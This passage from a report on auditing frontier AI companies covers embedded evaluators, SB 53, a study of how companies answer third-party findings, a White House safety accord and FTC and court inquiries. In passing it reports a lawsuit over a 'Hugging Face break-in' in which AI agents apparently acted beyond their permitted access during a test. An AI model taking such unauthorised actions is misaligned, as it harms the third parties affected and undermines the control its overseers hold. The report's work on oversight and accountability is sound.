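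The outside reviews of Risk Reports under Anthropic's current policy are instead meant to judge the company's account of its risks. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans a review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" outsider. The company also plans to keep complete logs of critical AI development, and a compliance auditor would probably learn more from those, if Anthropic allowed access.

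Some proposals would place outsiders in the company permanently. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Dario Amodei has called for evaluators with "employee-like access" who could verify that a company keeps its commitments. An embedded evaluator could have seen the engineer's message on 20 May before the launch, while an annual reviewer would have found it months later. But an evaluator who works beside staff every day may come to share their assumptions about which risks are normal.

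The Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53 gives government a larger role. Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted approaches similar to SB 53's.

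It will be hard to find people who are qualified for this work and have no ties to the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Such moves are why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, though these two do not discredit the report.

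### What companies do with outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest study of how companies respond to third-party evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard, using the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard.

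Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one led to binding action.

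The 86% is an upper estimate of how often companies did nothing, because a company may fix a flaw without crediting the outsider who found it, or keep quiet to avoid revealing how to exploit it. An auditor with access could look up each of the 154 findings in the company's internal records and see whether anyone assigned it, fixed it or closed it without action. The low rate of public responses is still a problem, since evaluators often cannot tell whether their work made anyone safer.

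Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants companies to have a duty to fix deficiencies, and she wants it to be clear who is responsible for fixing them.

### The White House accord

The largest voluntary commitment to outside audits so far is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft and Amazon have published safety policies but did not sign. President Donald Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

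Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four parts of the accord: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026), a Chinese news bulletin, reports that an independent committee of each company's board oversees the internal controls team and the auditors, and receives their reports. This could let auditors bypass executives who want to avoid delaying a launch.

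The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
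| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance |

Stan lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, as the sixth signatory. She notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

The order of the deadlines creates another problem. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they have to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor hired in December may at first have no standards to test those controls against. The board committee could then meet on 31 January without any audit results, and a company could meet every deadline before anyone had examined a release.

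Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), published by Federal News Network, calls for rules that stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai's firm sells AI audits and the other writer audits technology companies, so both could gain from such rules. They are still right about the incentive, because a company with four weeks to hire an auditor and no required standard of work has little reason to choose the most demanding auditor.

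### Evidence that companies must hand over

In a voluntary audit, the company decides what the auditor may see, but courts and government agencies can demand documents and testimony. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's did so on 29 September. The public may see little of what the company hands over unless a state brings a case or publishes its findings.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. The New York Post reported that the agency was drafting orders for documents and executive testimony. As of 7 October, Brinsa had seen no report that the agency had sent the orders.

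The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. If a company tells customers that its agents run in "isolated" environments, for example, investigators could compare that claim with the company's internal incident records. They would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important, so breaking a safety policy would not automatically violate the law.

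The FTC also plans to ask METR for information. METR's files could help investigators establish what a company knew and when. But if regulators regularly obtain evaluators' files, companies may give evaluators less access, and employees may speak less freely to them.

OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reported on 30 September that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow had filed it in a San Francisco court. They allege that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law, and argue that the company cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. If the case survives early challenges, the plaintiffs could obtain internal emails and question executives under oath. They might then learn what the on-call staff thought on 27 June, when the staff advised against stopping the test. A settlement could end the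 case before any of that became public.

The European Commission, which gained enforcement powers in August, could compare companies' conduct with the promises they made by signing the Code of Practice.

Whistleblowers can tell investigators which documents to ask for. Nobody wrote a waiver for the May launch, so a demand for "all waivers" would produce nothing about it, but the engineer could direct investigators to her message of 20 May. SB 53 protects some employees who report such things to the authorities. Brundage and colleagues suggest also rewarding people who reveal undisclosed uses of compute. Rewards might also attract weak or malicious accusations, so investigators would need logs or other records to check what they are told.

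### Lessons from financial auditing

The obvious objection to private audits is that the company pays the auditor. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An honest but unwelcome audit could have cost Andersen both fees. Homewood and colleagues therefore advise AI companies to choose reviewers who sell them no other services, but a reviewer may still want to be hired again the next year.

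Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these, because evidence about how well they work is limited. Fortune (2026) reports that a specialized insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI because it values audits as a check on compliance with the standards it writes. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit, but less reason to care about harms that its policies exclude.

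After Enron, the US created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. This would only partly answer Desai's question, because inspectors of financial auditors have repeatedly found lax attention to detail and too much reliance on procedural checklists.

Secrecy is harder to avoid in AI than in finance, because a full audit report might help someone steal a model or defeat its safeguards. Outsiders with access can also cause leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Auditors can reduce the danger by reading sensitive files only on the company's premises. If the auditor writes the public summary and states whether the redactions were reasonable, readers learn much more than from a company's announcement that it passed.

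A company might also behave well only for the audit. A Lawfare interview about AVERI's work calls this the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly follow every procedure only for the releases it expects an auditor to examine. Auditors can make this harder by choosing releases from before the audit was announced, because staff would have to fake consistent old records across several systems. Auditors could also check compute logs against invoices from the cloud provider, much as financial auditors check a company's accounts against bank statements.

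Some of this changed behaviour would be welcome. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. If staff never know which release an auditor will choose, they have a reason to follow the rules every time. But financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, even though much of the public believes that a clean audit rules it out. An AI company that passes a Level 2 audit should therefore not be able to advertise the result as proof that it hid nothing.

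The remaining objection is that a compliance reviewer applies the company's own policy, which the company may be able to rewrite next month, whereas financial auditors apply accounting rules that their clients did not write. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system" and so would pass almost any compliance audit. They want auditors to judge companies against the law and good industry practice as well.

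Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the commitments that are too vague to test. If a policy contained 40 commitments, for example, readers would learn more from a report that the company kept 12, broke 2, and wrote the other 26 too vaguely for the auditor to judge than from a reassuring statement that it "complied with its policy."
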